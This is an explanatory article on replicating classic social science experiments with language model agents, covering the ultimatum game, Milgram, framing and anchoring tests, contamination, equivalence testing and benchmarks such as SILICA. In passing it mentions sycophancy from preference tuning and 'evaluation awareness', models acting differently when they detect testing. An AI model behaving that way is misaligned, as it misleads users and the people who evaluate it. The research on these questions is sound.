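# Which classic social science experiments transfer to language model agents

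## How a human experiment is run on language models

Social scientists reuse certain experimental designs, called paradigms, with new groups of people. In the ultimatum game, one person proposes how to split a sum of money, and another either accepts the split or leaves both with nothing. In Solomon Asch's line test, a participant judges the length of a line after several other people have all given the same wrong answer. Other paradigms include naming games, public goods games and studies of how news or habits spread. Since 2022, researchers have been running these paradigms with language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, in place of the human participants, and comparing the outcome with the human benchmark, the published result for people. Sometimes the two agree closely, but the agreement is hard to interpret because the models learned from text that describes these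 same experiments.

### The participant

A language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. To produce a reply, the software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats. Developers pretrain the model by adjusting its internal numbers, up to a trillion or more of them, until it gives high probability to the tokens that actually come next in an enormous collection of writing. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes collections of trillions of tokens drawn from web pages, Wikipedia and books. Bose (2026) points out in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* that the training text contains detailed descriptions of famous experiments and their expected results.

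Pretraining produces a model that continues text. Developers then train it on instructions paired with good answers, and later on judgments about which of several answers is preferable. This last stage, preference tuning, makes the model follow instructions and avoid offensive replies. Researchers also consider it a source of sycophancy, the tendency to go along with whatever the user seems to expect. Human volunteers sometimes try to please the experimenter too, but not because of this kind of training.

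The experimenter can influence the model only through the text it receives, called the prompt. The system prompt is a standing part of this text that comes first and usually sets the role and general rules. Many experimenters add a persona, a description of a character or trait, which can be as short as a surname. Bose's agreeable persona is a single sentence about someone who is "warm, cooperative, and values group harmony highly".

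Giving the model a memory takes more work, because it retains nothing from one call to the next. A chatbot appears to remember a conversation only because its software resends the earlier turns with each new message. In a ten-round game, the experimenter's program has to include past rounds in each new prompt, and the experimenter has to choose how many. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) includes the last five rounds.

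The sampling temperature controls how random the reply is. At temperature 1, the software draws each token with the probability the model gives it. At a lower temperature T, it first raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales them to add up to one, which favours the most likely token. This can shift a result considerably. Suppose a model gives "accept" a probability of 80% and "reject" 20%, and one token decides the reply. At temperature 1, about 80 of 100 simulated players accept. At 0.7, the usual setting in both Bose's study and Bin Tareaf's, about 88 do, and at 0.3 about 99. Bose describes the choice of 0.7 as ad hoc.

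A language model agent is a model with a role, a task and usually some memory of past rounds. Its text replies count as actions.

### The ultimatum game, converted

Bin Tareaf's test bench, SILICA, includes a version of the ultimatum game with 100 points. The instructions that a human participant would read become a prompt. One player proposes a division of the points, and the other accepts or rejects it. A rejection leaves both with zero. A model might otherwise answer with several paragraphs on fairness, so the program requires a fixed format, typically a short record with labelled fields. The proposer's field might hold the number 40, which a parser, the code that reads the record, extracts. The program writes that offer into the responder's prompt, makes a second call, reads "accept" or "reject" from the reply in the same way, and records the points. An agent may add a reason in free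 text, which Bin Tareaf stores but never counts as behaviour.

Each run consists of fifty such games, and each model normally plays six runs under the standard conditions, so its average offer and rejection rate are based on about 300 games. The human benchmark, which Bin Tareaf takes from meta-analyses, is a mean offer of 40% of the sum and a rejection rate of 16%. The models play for points that exist only in the prompt, whereas people in these experiments usually play for money they can keep.

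Some replies don't fit the expected format, and how the program handles them can distort the results. If it silently replaced every unreadable reply with the first option on the list, it would create agreement among agents that had expressed none. In one supplementary test, Bin Tareaf substitutes a random option. Bose reports unreadable replies separately for each condition and records refusals to take part as a separate outcome.

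### Scripted peers, pairs and populations

The most controlled design uses a single model and scripts the other participants. In Bose's version of the Asch test, a script writes the answers of five confederates into a shared transcript before the model answers. This is faithful to the original, in which the confederates also followed instructions, and it removes any variation in the peers' behavior. Economic games can be scripted in the same way. Bin Tareaf gives responders a fixed schedule of nine offers between 10 and 50 points, with twenty games at each offer, so every model faces the same 180 decisions.

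A scripted schedule of moves lets the experimenter decide which situations a model faces. When two models play each other, each player's output becomes the other's input, and the experimenter loses that control. If a model always offers half as the proposer, a copy of it in the responder's role never sees a low offer, so a rejection rate of zero would not show how the responder treats unfairness. But a scripted opponent cannot adapt, and studies of bargaining or repeated cooperation often need one that can.

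In the largest arrangement, a whole population interacts. Bin Tareaf's naming game has 24 agents. The program pairs them at random, and each agent in a pair proposes a name from a pool of ten. The experimenter watches for a shared name to emerge over up to 3,000 interactions. Other simulations place up to a million agents on an imitation social network. In *Beyond Static Responses*, Haase and Pokutta (2025) arrange language model systems on six levels, from a model that answers isolated prompts without memory to large populations whose members adapt to one another, so that norms can form and opinions can spread.

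Experiments on populations of agents show the most interesting social phenomena, but they are also the hardest to interpret. Van Duijn and colleagues warn that small differences in one agent's output affect everything that follows, so two runs of the same set-up can end differently. Because the 24 agents in a run are not independent, the whole run counts as one observation for a question about the group. For this reason, Bin Tareaf plans thirty separate runs of each repeated game per model under standard conditions. Van Duijn and colleagues add that it is difficult to tell which patterns result from the interaction and which the models retrieve from training.

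### The first Turing Experiments

The practice took shape in 2022 with much simpler tools. Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2023) proposed the Turing Experiment in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, first posted in August 2022. It extends Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine has to pass for one person, by requiring the machine to simulate a whole sample of participants. The test is whether the simulated sample shows the same finding as the human sample. The prompts should contain no data from the original study. Ideally the training text would contain none either, but Aher and colleagues conceded that this is hard to enforce with models that other people have trained.

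The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-3 family and, in the last of four experiments, ChatGPT and GPT-4, all now several generations old. They gave the model an unfinished record of an experiment to continue, whereas today's method is to instruct the model to play a game. The ultimatum prompt said that Mr. Wagner had received $10 and offered Ms. Huang $4, and broke off after "Ms. Huang decides to". The researchers then read the probabilities of "accept" and "reject" directly, so they did not need to sample repeatedly. The two probabilities add up to the validity rate, Z, which is the share of continuations that give a usable answer. The simulated acceptance rate is the probability of "accept" divided by Z. The researchers reworded prompts until Z was close to 1 and looked at the results only afterwards, so that they could not pick the wording that gave the answer they hoped for.

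Variety among participants came from names alone. With 500 surnames from US census data, in equal numbers from five racial groups, and the titles Mr. and Ms., they built 10,000 pairs of players and put eleven offers, from $0 to $10, to each. The largest model in this experiment, text-davinci-002, gave a curve close to the human one: it almost always accepted offers of half or more and rarely accepted $0 or $1. The smaller models hardly responded to the size of the offer. Two of them accepted nearly everything and one rejected nearly everything. Even the good curve had an oddity inside it. Simulated men accepted $2 from a woman 60% of the time, while simulated women accepted $2 from a man 20% of the time. Human studies have found gender differences in this game, but not consistently, so it is unclear what a gap of that size reproduces. (Later ultimatum studies tell a more mixed story.)

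The second experiment concerned garden path sentences, which are grammatical but lead the reader to misread their structure. In "The old man the boat," for example, "man" is the verb. Text-davinci-002 rated each of the 24 published examples ungrammatical more often than the same sentence with a clarifying comma. The effect also appeared with 24 new examples that Aher and colleagues wrote, although the harder of the two sentence types in the published set was the easier one in the new set.

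Stanley Milgram's 1963 obedience study was harder to simulate because it has many steps. An experimenter orders the participant to give a learner, played by an actor, electric shocks that rise in 30 steps to 450 volts. In the simulation, the program narrated each step, the model wrote a sentence about what the participant did, and another call to the same model classified that sentence as a shock or a refusal. After a refusal, the program added one of Milgram's scripted prods, such as "please continue". In early trials, the model kept writing that the participant had ended the experiment, but the program continued, so the researchers added a check for whether the experiment had ended. In one record, the participant pressed a red stop button that the instructions hadn't mentioned.

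Of 100 simulated participants, 75 went to the end, compared with 26 of Milgram's 40. The timing of the exits is more informative than the totals. Of the 25 simulated participants who stopped early, 18 did so at 300 volts, where the learner starts pounding on the wall, and that was also the most common stopping point among Milgram's participants. The training text almost certainly covered Milgram's experiment, so Aher and colleagues also invented a scenario in which a participant keeps a sleepy driver awake by submerging the driver's chamber in water. Again, 75 of 100 obeyed to the end, and exits rose sharply once the driver stopped driving and honked for help. This makes it unlikely that the model was just reciting Milgram's wording. It is weaker evidence that the model wasn't relying on knowledge of the plot, because the new scenario shares that plot, as the researchers acknowledge.

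Aher and colleagues failed to reproduce the wisdom of crowds, the finding that the middle estimate of a group can be far better than most individual guesses. In 1907 Francis Galton published an analysis of 787 guesses at the weight of an ox, and their median was off by less than 1%. The effect depends on people being wrong in different ways. Aher and colleagues put ten general-knowledge questions, five of them from a study with human answers, to 1,500 simulated people. Asked for the melting point of aluminium, which is 660 degrees Celsius, people in that study gave a median of 240, and the middle half of their answers spanned 532 degrees. With text-davinci-003, the median simulated person answered 660, and so did everyone in the middle half. On all ten questions, including the speed of light in metres per second, the median was correct and the middle half of the answers were identical.

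Aher and colleagues named this the hyper-accuracy distortion and suspected that it came from the training that makes models truthful and helpful. A result from davinci, an older GPT-3 model without that training, fits that suspicion: its median answer for aluminium was 435, and its answers had an even wider spread than the human ones. OpenAI had not published how the models differed, so the cause remained a hypothesis. Still, a change that improves a model as an assistant can make it worse at imitating a person who does not know the answer.

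### Two reasons to run them

The first reason is to replace human participants, or at least need fewer of them. Recruiting people is slow and expensive, and some studies would be unethical. Aher and colleagues give the example of testing what to say to a suicidal person, where a bad experimental condition could lead to deaths. Simulation is also cheaper. Bin Tareaf put twelve models through more than 9,000 runs on one consumer graphics card. Haase and Pokutta hope for social experiments at a scale that would be impossible with human participants. Van Duijn and colleagues are more cautious, and would use simulated societies to generate hypotheses and try out designs before a field study, not to replace it.

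The second reason is that classic experiments are a ready-made way to measure how susceptible agents are to social pressure. Companies now deploy agents that make sequences of decisions, deal with other agents and take in persuasive messages, and Bose notes that this susceptibility has engineering consequences.

The same result has to be judged differently for each of these purposes. Suppose a model playing the responder rejects every offer below 50 points. It would be useless as a substitute for people, who are offered 40 points on average and reject only about 16% of offers. But a company about to let the model negotiate with suppliers would still want to know how it behaves, and could act on the result without a human benchmark.

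## Three claims that a successful replication could support

When language model agents reproduce a human result, the agreement can support three different claims. The stand-in claim is that the agents behave enough like people to replace human participants. The mechanism claim is that a similar process produces the result in agents and in people. Social scientists need this claim if they want to learn from the agents why people behave as they do. The agent claim is that the result is a real and stable fact about how the agents behave, whether or not people behave the same way. Predicting what a deployed agent will do requires this claim.

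### How the claims come apart in one game

Each claim can hold without the other two. The ultimatum game can serve as an example, if we assume that human responders reject low offers because they resent unfair treatment and will give up money to punish it.

Suppose developers train a model on records of thousands of ultimatum games. When asked to answer as a participant, it rejects offers of each size about as often as people do, so it can stand in for people in this game. But it has learned only the rejection rates, and when a company tells it to negotiate with suppliers, it accepts whatever they offer. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (Madden, 2025) similarly warns that training on economic games can make a model very good at predicting those games without giving it a general understanding of fairness or reciprocity.

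By contrast, suppose a model rejects every offer below 50 points, however the prompt is worded, because it applies a fixed rule that shares must be equal. In that case, only the agent claim holds.

The mechanism claim can also be true when the other two are false. A model might weigh money against unfairness in much the same way as people do, but give unfairness so much weight that it rejects offers far more often than they do. It might also show this trade-off only under one particular persona.

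### What contamination does to each claim

Contamination occurs when published accounts of an experiment in a model's training text influence the result. A contaminated result cannot support the mechanism claim. If a model rejects an offer of 20 points out of 100 because textbooks report that people do, the rejection is not evidence of how a sense of unfairness leads to rejection.

Memorisation also weakens the stand-in claim, though less obviously. A model that has memorised a human result can reproduce it, but researchers want a stand-in for experiments that nobody has run on people. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, describe the usual procedure as "validate-then-simulate", in which researchers show that a model agrees with people in some experiments and then use it alone in related ones. If the training text covered the validation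 experiments but not the new ones, the agreement overstates how well the model will match people in the new ones. The largest commercial models tend to imitate people best, but their developers typically publish only the date at which the training text ends, so outsiders cannot check whether it covered the validation experiments.

Researchers can define a finite set of scenarios, such as every combination of group size and starting budget in a cooperation game, and test a random sample of them on people. Even if the model has memorised some of the scenarios, its error on that sample is a fair estimate of its error across the whole set, though not of its error on scenarios outside it.

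The agent claim can hold despite contamination. Suppose a model learned from the literature that proposers offer about 40%, and it offers 40% when it bargains for a company. The company pays the same amount wherever the model picked up the habit. But the behaviour must also appear outside the recognisable test. If the model offers 40% only when the prompt resembles the textbook game, the experiment has measured how it answers textbook questions. An invented version, such as two departments dividing a computing budget under the same rules, would test whether the behaviour extends beyond the textbook game.

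In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) defend their naming-game experiments partly with this reasoning. They argue that even if the agents have learned from training that repeating a choice that worked is sensible, this is a natural inference from the instructions, and the population's behaviour still needs explaining. They are less confident about the ultimatum game, whose human result is well known. In informal tests in early 2024, most models they asked cited the existing literature as the basis for their choices. Such answers are weak evidence either way, because a model's explanation can leave out features of the prompt that demonstrably changed its answer, as Hullman and colleagues point out.

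### Level, direction and trajectory

The word "match" is also ambiguous. Agents match a level if their average is close to the human average at a given point. They match a direction if their behaviour shifts the same way as people's when the experiment changes or as rounds pass. They match a trajectory if their behaviour follows the same course as people's from start to finish.

In a public goods game, each player decides how much of a private budget to put into a common pot that benefits everyone. People typically contribute about 50% at first and about 15% by the tenth round. Agents that contribute 50% in every round match only the starting level. Agents whose contributions fall from 90% to 70% match only the direction of the change. To match the trajectory, their contributions must fall from about 50% to about 15%.

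The direction of an effect is the easiest of the three to match, but it can be misleading, because a model that finds effects almost everywhere will score high on any list of effects that exist. Hullman and colleagues discuss a study by Cui and colleagues of 156 published experiments, in which language models reproduced the direction and statistical significance of up to 81% of the main effects. But in experiments where people had shown no significant effect, the simulations produced one in up to 83% of cases, depending on the model.

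### Testing for equivalence

An ordinary significance test is a poor way to establish that agents match a human level. It tests for a difference, so a study with a few noisy runs can miss a real difference and appear to show a match. An equivalence test requires evidence of the match itself. The researcher decides in advance how large a difference would still count as negligible, then claims a match only if the data rule out anything larger.

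Bin Tareaf uses the standard version, two one-sided tests at the 5% level. One test must rule out that the agents' average is below the human figure by the margin or more, and the other must rule out that it is above by that much. Both tests pass exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely inside the margin.

For ultimatum offers, the human figure is 0.40 of the sum and the margin is 0.05, so the interval for the difference between the model's average offer and the human figure has to fit between −0.05 and +0.05. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B offered 0.40 on average, and its six runs were identical to two decimal places. It passes because the difference is zero and the interval has almost no width.

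Meta's Llama-3.1-8B offered 0.47, with a standard deviation of 0.02 across six runs. The difference is 0.07, and its standard error is 0.02 divided by the square root of six, or about 0.008. For six runs, the 90% interval extends 2.015 standard errors to each side, from about 0.054 to 0.086, so the model fails. It would have passed with a margin of 0.10, which is why the margin has to be fixed before anyone sees the data.

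A mean close to the human one is not enough to show equivalence. A model might make a mean offer of 0.42, with a standard deviation of 0.06. An ordinary test would find no significant difference from people, but the interval for the difference runs from about −0.03 to 0.07, so the model fails the equivalence test. More runs might settle whether the two are equivalent.

The test compares only averages. Qwen2.5-14B would pass even if it offered exactly 40 every time, although people's offers vary. Bin Tareaf acknowledges that a comparison with the full distribution of human decisions would be stricter, and makes that comparison for one game.

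### How SILICA works

These figures come from SILICA, a test bench that applies this standard to five types of game. Bin Tareaf publicly posted the analysis plan and human benchmarks on 15 August 2026, about three hours before the first run.

| Game | What the agents decide | Human benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated prisoner's dilemma | Whether to cooperate with a partner or exploit them, over ten rounds | Cooperation in 20% to 50% of choices, declining over time |
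| Public goods, with and without punishment | How much of 20 points to contribute, over ten rounds | About 50% in round one, 15% in round ten |
| Bargaining (ultimatum, dictator and trust games) | How much to offer, give away, send or return | Offers of 40%, gifts of 28%, 50% sent, 37% of the available amount returned |
| 11–20 game | Which number of points to request, with a bonus for asking exactly one less than the other player | The full distribution of choices, with 17 the most common |
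| Naming game | Which of ten names to propose | A shared name always emerges, and a committed minority of 21% to 25% can overturn it |

Bin Tareaf compares the whole distribution of choices only for the 11–20 game. The measure is the average distance the agents' choices would have to shift to match the human distribution, divided by the scale's width of nine points. A score of 0.1 thus means an average shift of 0.9 points.

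The twelve models are open-weight, so anyone can download them, and they played 9,115 runs. Bin Tareaf tested the standard set-up and fifteen variations, each with a single change, though not every variation in every game. Six variations change only how the information is presented, for instance by listing the two actions in the opposite order or laying out the persona as a table. The other nine change what the agents are told or how they run, for instance by using a selfish persona, a shorter memory or a lower temperature.

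Other versions change the payoffs so that the result known from the literature no longer earns the most points. In the changed ultimatum game, a responder who rejects an offer receives 40 points, so a model that accepts 30 or rejects 45 is not responding to the new payoff.

Bin Tareaf then grades each finding on three tiers:

- **Tier 1, exploratory:** the finding appears under standard conditions in at least one model.
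- **Tier 2, robust:** the human effect also keeps its direction in at least 80% of the altered set-ups, in at least three model families, and does not reverse under changed payoffs.
- **Tier 3, transferable:** the finding also passes the equivalence test, and a reading of the transcripts is consistent with the mechanism known from the human experiment.

No finding reached Tier 3, and only the emergence of a shared name reached Tier 2.

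The main limit of this evidence is the choice of models. All twelve had to be small enough to fit on one consumer graphics card, and the only one trained for extended reasoning is distilled from a larger model. Bin Tareaf says that the results do not establish how frontier models behave. The problem of sensitivity may also persist in better models. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, found that merely reformatting a persona changed cooperation by 76 percentage points in OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and by one point in another model.

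Small models make thousands of runs affordable. In *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) estimated the cost of a single run with 100 agents, each interacting ten times in each of 100 steps. At June 2025 prices, the run would cost $5 with OpenAI's cheapest model and $100 with the more capable GPT-4.1. A thousand runs with GPT-4.1 would cost $100,000.

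### Is Tier 3 the right standard?

SILICA is stricter than common practice. Larooij and Törnberg reviewed 35 simulations of human social behaviour published or posted by March 2025. Fifteen relied entirely on subjective judgments of whether the output was plausible, sometimes made by another language model, and most of the 35 reported only one run. A claim above Tier 1 would be hard to support with such a study.

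Tier 3 is too strict for some purposes, though. It requires both the stand-in claim and the mechanism claim, so a model that predicted people perfectly through a process unlike theirs would fail. The older literature on agent-based models, which simulate many interacting individuals, has a more flexible principle. Larooij and Törnberg take it from Robert Sargent, who asks whether a model's output is accurate enough for its intended purpose within its intended range of use. Ye and colleagues also match the evidence they require to the claim. They would accept modest checks for a study that only generates hypotheses, but require more for an explanation of why an outcome emerges, and the most for policy advice.

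Tier 3 may be too weak a standard for replacing participants. Suppose supporters of two parties each donate $10 on average, and a model predicts $11 for one party and $9 for the other. The overall average is right, but the predictions show a $2 gap between the parties that doesn't exist. Hullman and colleagues cite a simulation of this problem in which a model labelled 90% of cases correctly. An analysis based on those labels was still off by about 30%, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

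Robert Axtell and Joshua Epstein proposed a stricter standard in 1994. The blog post *Epstein's levels for agent based models performance* summarises its four levels, which are a caricature of reality, qualitative agreement with patterns in the population, quantitative agreement with those patterns, and quantitative agreement at the level of individuals. SILICA's equivalence test on averages belongs on the third level. But the 1994 scale doesn't test whether agreement holds when the wording changes, which hardly mattered when researchers wrote the agents' rules themselves.

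Written rules also helped with explanation. Epstein (1999) describes an agent-based model as demonstrating that a given set of individual rules is sufficient to generate a social pattern. Other rules might generate it too, but anyone can inspect the ones the model used. Nobody can inspect a language model's rules in this way, and a transcript consistent with the human mechanism may also be consistent with several others.

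Bin Tareaf ran into this problem. Agents in the naming game agreed so quickly that they first seemed to be retrieving a name from memory rather than negotiating. But all the agents had seen the names in the same order. When each agent received a shuffled list, most groups still agreed but took longer, and signs of negotiation appeared. Reading the transcripts had suggested that the shared order might explain the quick agreement, but testing this took an experiment. Tier 3 would be more convincing as a test of mechanism if it required such an experiment.

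The ladder fits the agent claim worst. Its robustness score counts how often the effect keeps the direction it has in people, so agents that reliably do the opposite score zero, even though their behaviour is stable. Agents can also satisfy the condition on changed payoffs by ignoring the payoffs. In that version of the naming game, agents earn points for choosing different names, and people would presumably stop agreeing. Agents that keep agreeing meet the condition, although the changed payoffs should expose this behaviour as a failure to respond to incentives.

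Larooij and Törnberg judge the whole field more harshly. Researchers have traditionally justified agent-based models by fitting them closely to data or by keeping them simple enough that anyone can follow the mechanism. Simulations built on language models are hard to calibrate and far from simple, so they appear to contribute neither empirical findings nor theoretical insight to social science. But the review covers only simulations that aim to reproduce human behaviour. A study of how the agents themselves behave doesn't need to match human behaviour, and researchers can test its claims directly on the systems that companies deploy.

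## How knowledge of the published experiment can produce the human result

Researchers use "contamination" and "data leakage" for several processes that weaken different claims. A classic framing experiment helps to distinguish them. Participants learn that a disease threatens 600 people and choose between two programmes. One saves 200 people for certain, and the other has a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. Most people choose the certain option. Other participants read the same choice in terms of deaths, so that 400 people die for certain under one programme and there is a two-in-three chance that all 600 die under the other. Most of them choose the gamble. The share choosing the certain option differs between the two versions by about 50 percentage points.

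### Four kinds of contamination

The simplest way for a model to reproduce the human result is to recall a published number. A model that has read about the 50-point gap might choose the certain option about as often as people did in the published experiment. Recall rules out the mechanism claim and can support the stand-in claim only for published experiments. A company also can't use a recalled result to predict how the model will choose between two shipping contracts.

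A model can also act out the expected result when it has no figure to recall. It recognises the framing experiment, has learned that people avoid risk when facing gains and seek it when facing losses, and answers accordingly. It can apply this knowledge to new content, so it could predict the direction of the effect in a new variant of a known experiment, but not an effect that nobody has described. The mechanism claim fails again, because the original participants didn't know what the experimenters expected. The agent claim holds wherever the model recognises the situation.

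If the prompt names the experiment, the name can work as an instruction. A model in a "conformity experiment" may conform because the word describes what to do, even if its training data included nothing about Asch. In Bose's tests, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B followed a wrong majority only when the prompt named the Asch experiment. A result produced this way supports none of the three claims, but experimenters can prevent it by leaving the name out. "Framing" is a weaker hint than "conformity" because it doesn't indicate which option to choose. A model that shows the human pattern when the prompt uses "framing" has probably learned the finding as well.

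Finally, models learn general habits from human writing. The training text is full of people who hold on to a sure gain or take a risk to avoid a loss, and a model may do the same without having read about any framing experiment. This influence doesn't undermine the agent claim, and the hope of replacing human participants depends on it. It's less clear whether it undermines the mechanism claim, because a model could learn to make the choices people make without learning the process behind them. The dispute over data leakage in the naming game is partly about whether such general knowledge counts as leakage.

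### Asking the model

The easiest test is to ask the model whether it recognises the setup. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, showed 14 models the rules of a naming game. They asked whether the rules resembled any known theory, what the best move was after a success, and how the game would end. Each model answered ten times. Most identified a coordination game and said to repeat a successful choice, and many also predicted that the group would converge.

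The question is leading because it suggests there is something to recognise. A capable model can also work out from the payoffs alone that it should repeat a choice that has just earned 100 points. Even if the model does recognise the experiment, its answer shows only what it can retrieve when asked, which may not be what it uses when it plays.

Studies that compare recognition with behaviour have found little connection. Bin Tareaf asked the SILICA models, outside the games, to name the paradigm from its instructions, and their answers predicted none of the behavioural results. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CogGym*, tested newer and larger models on experiments about everyday reasoning. Given the materials of a published study and no internet access, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro produced the paper's exact title in 29 of 175 cases, Gemini 3 Flash in 18 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 in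 five. The similarity between the recalled title and the real one did not correlate significantly with how well the model's answers matched people's for any of the three models.

This is reassuring, but a model may know a finding without knowing the paper's title. The three correlations were also slightly positive, between 0.10 and 0.12, and the sample was too small to rule out a weak relationship. Most of these studies are much less famous than Asch's or Milgram's.

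Models sometimes show without being asked that they recognize an experiment. *Framing the Game* (2025), a study of Claude, Llama and GPT-4 models, found that they mentioned game theory or the prisoner's dilemma in 16.5% to 70.5% of their justifications for decisions, depending on the model. Cooperation differed only a little depending on whether the justification mentioned game theory. That comparison can't isolate the effect of recognition, because the scenarios that prompted such remarks may also have differed in other ways.

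### Changing the cover story

Another approach is to disguise the experiment. *FAIRGAME* (2025) turned the prisoner's dilemma into a story about plane crash survivors who decide whether to hunt together on an uninhabited island. Cooperation stayed as high as before. But when asked, the models identified the story as a prisoner's dilemma, so the disguise had not ruled out recognition.

The new story may also have encouraged cooperation, since stranded survivors have reasons to help each other. A cover story changes the social situation as well as the wording, and either change can affect the result. Barrie and Törnberg doubt that disguising a game can work at all, because a model can recognise its structure even when the symbols are unfamiliar. They consider a new game safer, but researchers must first find out how people play it.

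### Naming the experiment and replacing its content

In Bose's benchmark, PsyAgentBench, the prompt either names the experiment (the named condition) or presents the same task as routine work (the blind condition). The task either uses the textbook content (the canonical version) or keeps the structure but replaces the content (the invented version), for example by using fictional logistics failures instead of the disease outbreak. Each experiment runs in all four combinations, with and without a persona.

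An effect that disappears in the blind condition depends on the name. An effect that disappears in the invented version probably depends on familiar content. The released data contain 41,904 model calls from seven experiments, two of which did not convert properly. Only gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from 2025, went through all of the other five. Without a persona, it gave these results on three of them:

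| Effect | People | Canonical, blind | Canonical, named | Invented, blind | Invented, named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing | about 0.50 | 0.020 | 0.619 | 0.019 | 0.787 |
| Anchoring | about 0.49 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.951 | 1.010 |
| Sunk cost | about 0.35 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

The framing score is the share of responses that choose the certain option when the prompt describes gains, minus the share when it describes losses. In the blind condition, the model almost always chose the certain option, so the wording had little effect. When the prompt named the experiment, the model chose the certain option 99.4% of the time with gains and 37.5% with losses, a difference of 0.619. With invented content, the difference grew to 0.787.

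This increase is hard to explain by recall. The published figure is for the disease scenario, so a model reproducing it should come closest to 0.50 there and show a smaller effect in a scenario with no published figure, but the opposite happened.

A learned script could still produce this result. A model that has learned the general rule of choosing certainty for gains and gambles for losses can apply it to logistics as easily as to disease. It may even apply the rule more consistently to logistics, because the disease scenario could prompt memorised answers that interfere with it. Bose also considers evaluation awareness, meaning that the model behaves differently because it can tell that someone is testing it. The comparison also rests on only one scenario of each kind, and a model may be more willing to gamble with freight than with lives.

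Bose proposes a further test that gives the experiment the wrong name, for instance by calling the framing task an anchoring study, but has not yet run it. The framing effect should remain if any mention of a psychology experiment is enough to change the model's behaviour, and disappear if the model needs the correct name to select the right script.

### Is anchoring a bias here?

In an anchoring experiment, participants first judge whether a quantity is above or below a given number, such as whether a river is longer or shorter than 500 kilometres, and then give their own estimate. Their estimates tend to shift towards that number, called the anchor. The anchoring index is the difference between the estimates after a high and a low anchor, divided by the difference between the anchors. If anchors of 100 and 200 lead to estimates of 130 and 180, the index is 50/100, or 0.5.

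On general-knowledge questions, gpt-oss-120B gave the answer it knew and ignored the anchor, so its anchoring index was exactly zero. For invented commodities, it roughly repeated the anchor, with an index between 0.90 and 1.01 across all personas and both naming conditions. The name of the experiment made almost no difference, so neither a script nor obedience to the name explains the result well.

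The model's anchoring may not be a bias either. Suppose someone averages their own estimate *k* with the anchor, giving the anchor a weight *w* between 0 and 1. They answer *wH* + (1 − *w*)*k* after a high anchor *H* and *wL* + (1 − *w*)*k* after a low anchor *L*. The two answers differ by *w*(*H* − *L*), so the anchoring index is *w*. This weight should be 0 for a person who knows the answer and 1 for a person who knows nothing and takes the anchor as a clue. The model's indices, which were zero or close to 1, fit this rule. People's typical index of about 0.49 comes from questions on which they have partial knowledge, and Bose did not test the model on such questions.

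How much weight an anchor deserves, if any, depends on its source. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) uses prompts that attribute a number either to an unrelated random-number generator or to a "reliable reference source". The difference between the two anchoring indices shows whether the model takes the source into account. However, the questions have known answers, so a well-informed model could reasonably ignore both numbers. Pairing random numbers with questions about invented quantities would be more revealing, although a model that had to answer would have no better basis for its estimate than the random number.

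### Knowing a bias does not always produce it

The sunk cost effect is people's tendency to continue a failing project because they have already spent money on it. Bose found no sign of it under any condition. Across the twelve combinations of name, content and persona, nine scores were exactly zero and the other three were within 0.019 of zero. The scenarios explicitly described the project's prospects as poor and abandoning it as more cost-effective, which may have prevented the effect. Still, naming the effect did not produce it, even though textbooks describe it too.

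*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) tested seven models and found that anchoring was the only bias that consistently ran in the same direction as in humans. The other biases ran in the opposite direction in every model, with one exception. Knowledge of the literature might contribute to these reversals, because texts that describe a bias usually present it as a mistake to avoid. A result that differs from the human one therefore doesn't prove that the model is free of contamination.

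### Changed payoffs and unpublished studies

Changing the payoffs can distinguish a model that calculates from one that repeats the literature. In SILICA's ultimatum game, a rejection pays 40 points, so a responder who calculates rejects offers below 40. A responder who has learned that people reject offers below about 30 will also turn down 20 and accept 45, so only offers between 30 and 40 distinguish the two.

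Only one of Bin Tareaf's twelve models set its threshold where the new payoff required. The others may have failed because they don't respond to payoffs, so their failures don't prove that they were following the literature. Success in the changed game also doesn't show where the behaviour in the original game came from, because a model may be able to calculate the answer and still repeat the textbook one when given the textbook game. The test also depends on changing payoffs, so it can't be applied to anchoring or framing experiments in their usual form.

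A model cannot have learned a result from its training text if nobody had published the result when that text ended. Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues used this fact in *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments* (2026), a study of 70 survey experiments with 119,330 American participants. They had GPT-4, a model from 2023, answer as the participants would, and compared the simulated effects with the 469 real ones. An earlier version, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reported an overall correlation of 0.85. The correlation stayed high for studies that were not public at the training cutoff.

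This is good evidence for a limited claim that models can stand in for human participants. But a high correlation doesn't mean that the predicted effect sizes are right. If a model doubled every effect, its predictions would still correlate perfectly with the human results, and GPT-4 did systematically overestimate the effects. A new survey experiment may also resemble older ones closely enough for a script to work. The participants only answered survey questions, so the result is little evidence of how agents behave when they interact over many rounds.

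### People who have learned the theory

Human participants can also know the literature. In 1991 John Carter and Michael Irons reported that economics students offered less than other students in a $10 ultimatum game, as Benjafield, James and Soroka (2000) recount in *Are economists rational or just different?*. Barrie and Törnberg cite the study as a human form of data leakage, although they say it was about coordination games.

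The difference might come from the kind of person who chooses economics. Carter and Irons concluded that economists are "born, not made", a conclusion Frey and Meier (2003) quote in a review of mixed evidence. Frank, Gilovich and Regan (1993) point to another problem in an earlier study of economics graduate students. The economics students were probably mostly male, the comparison groups were half female, and men tend to cooperate less in such experiments.

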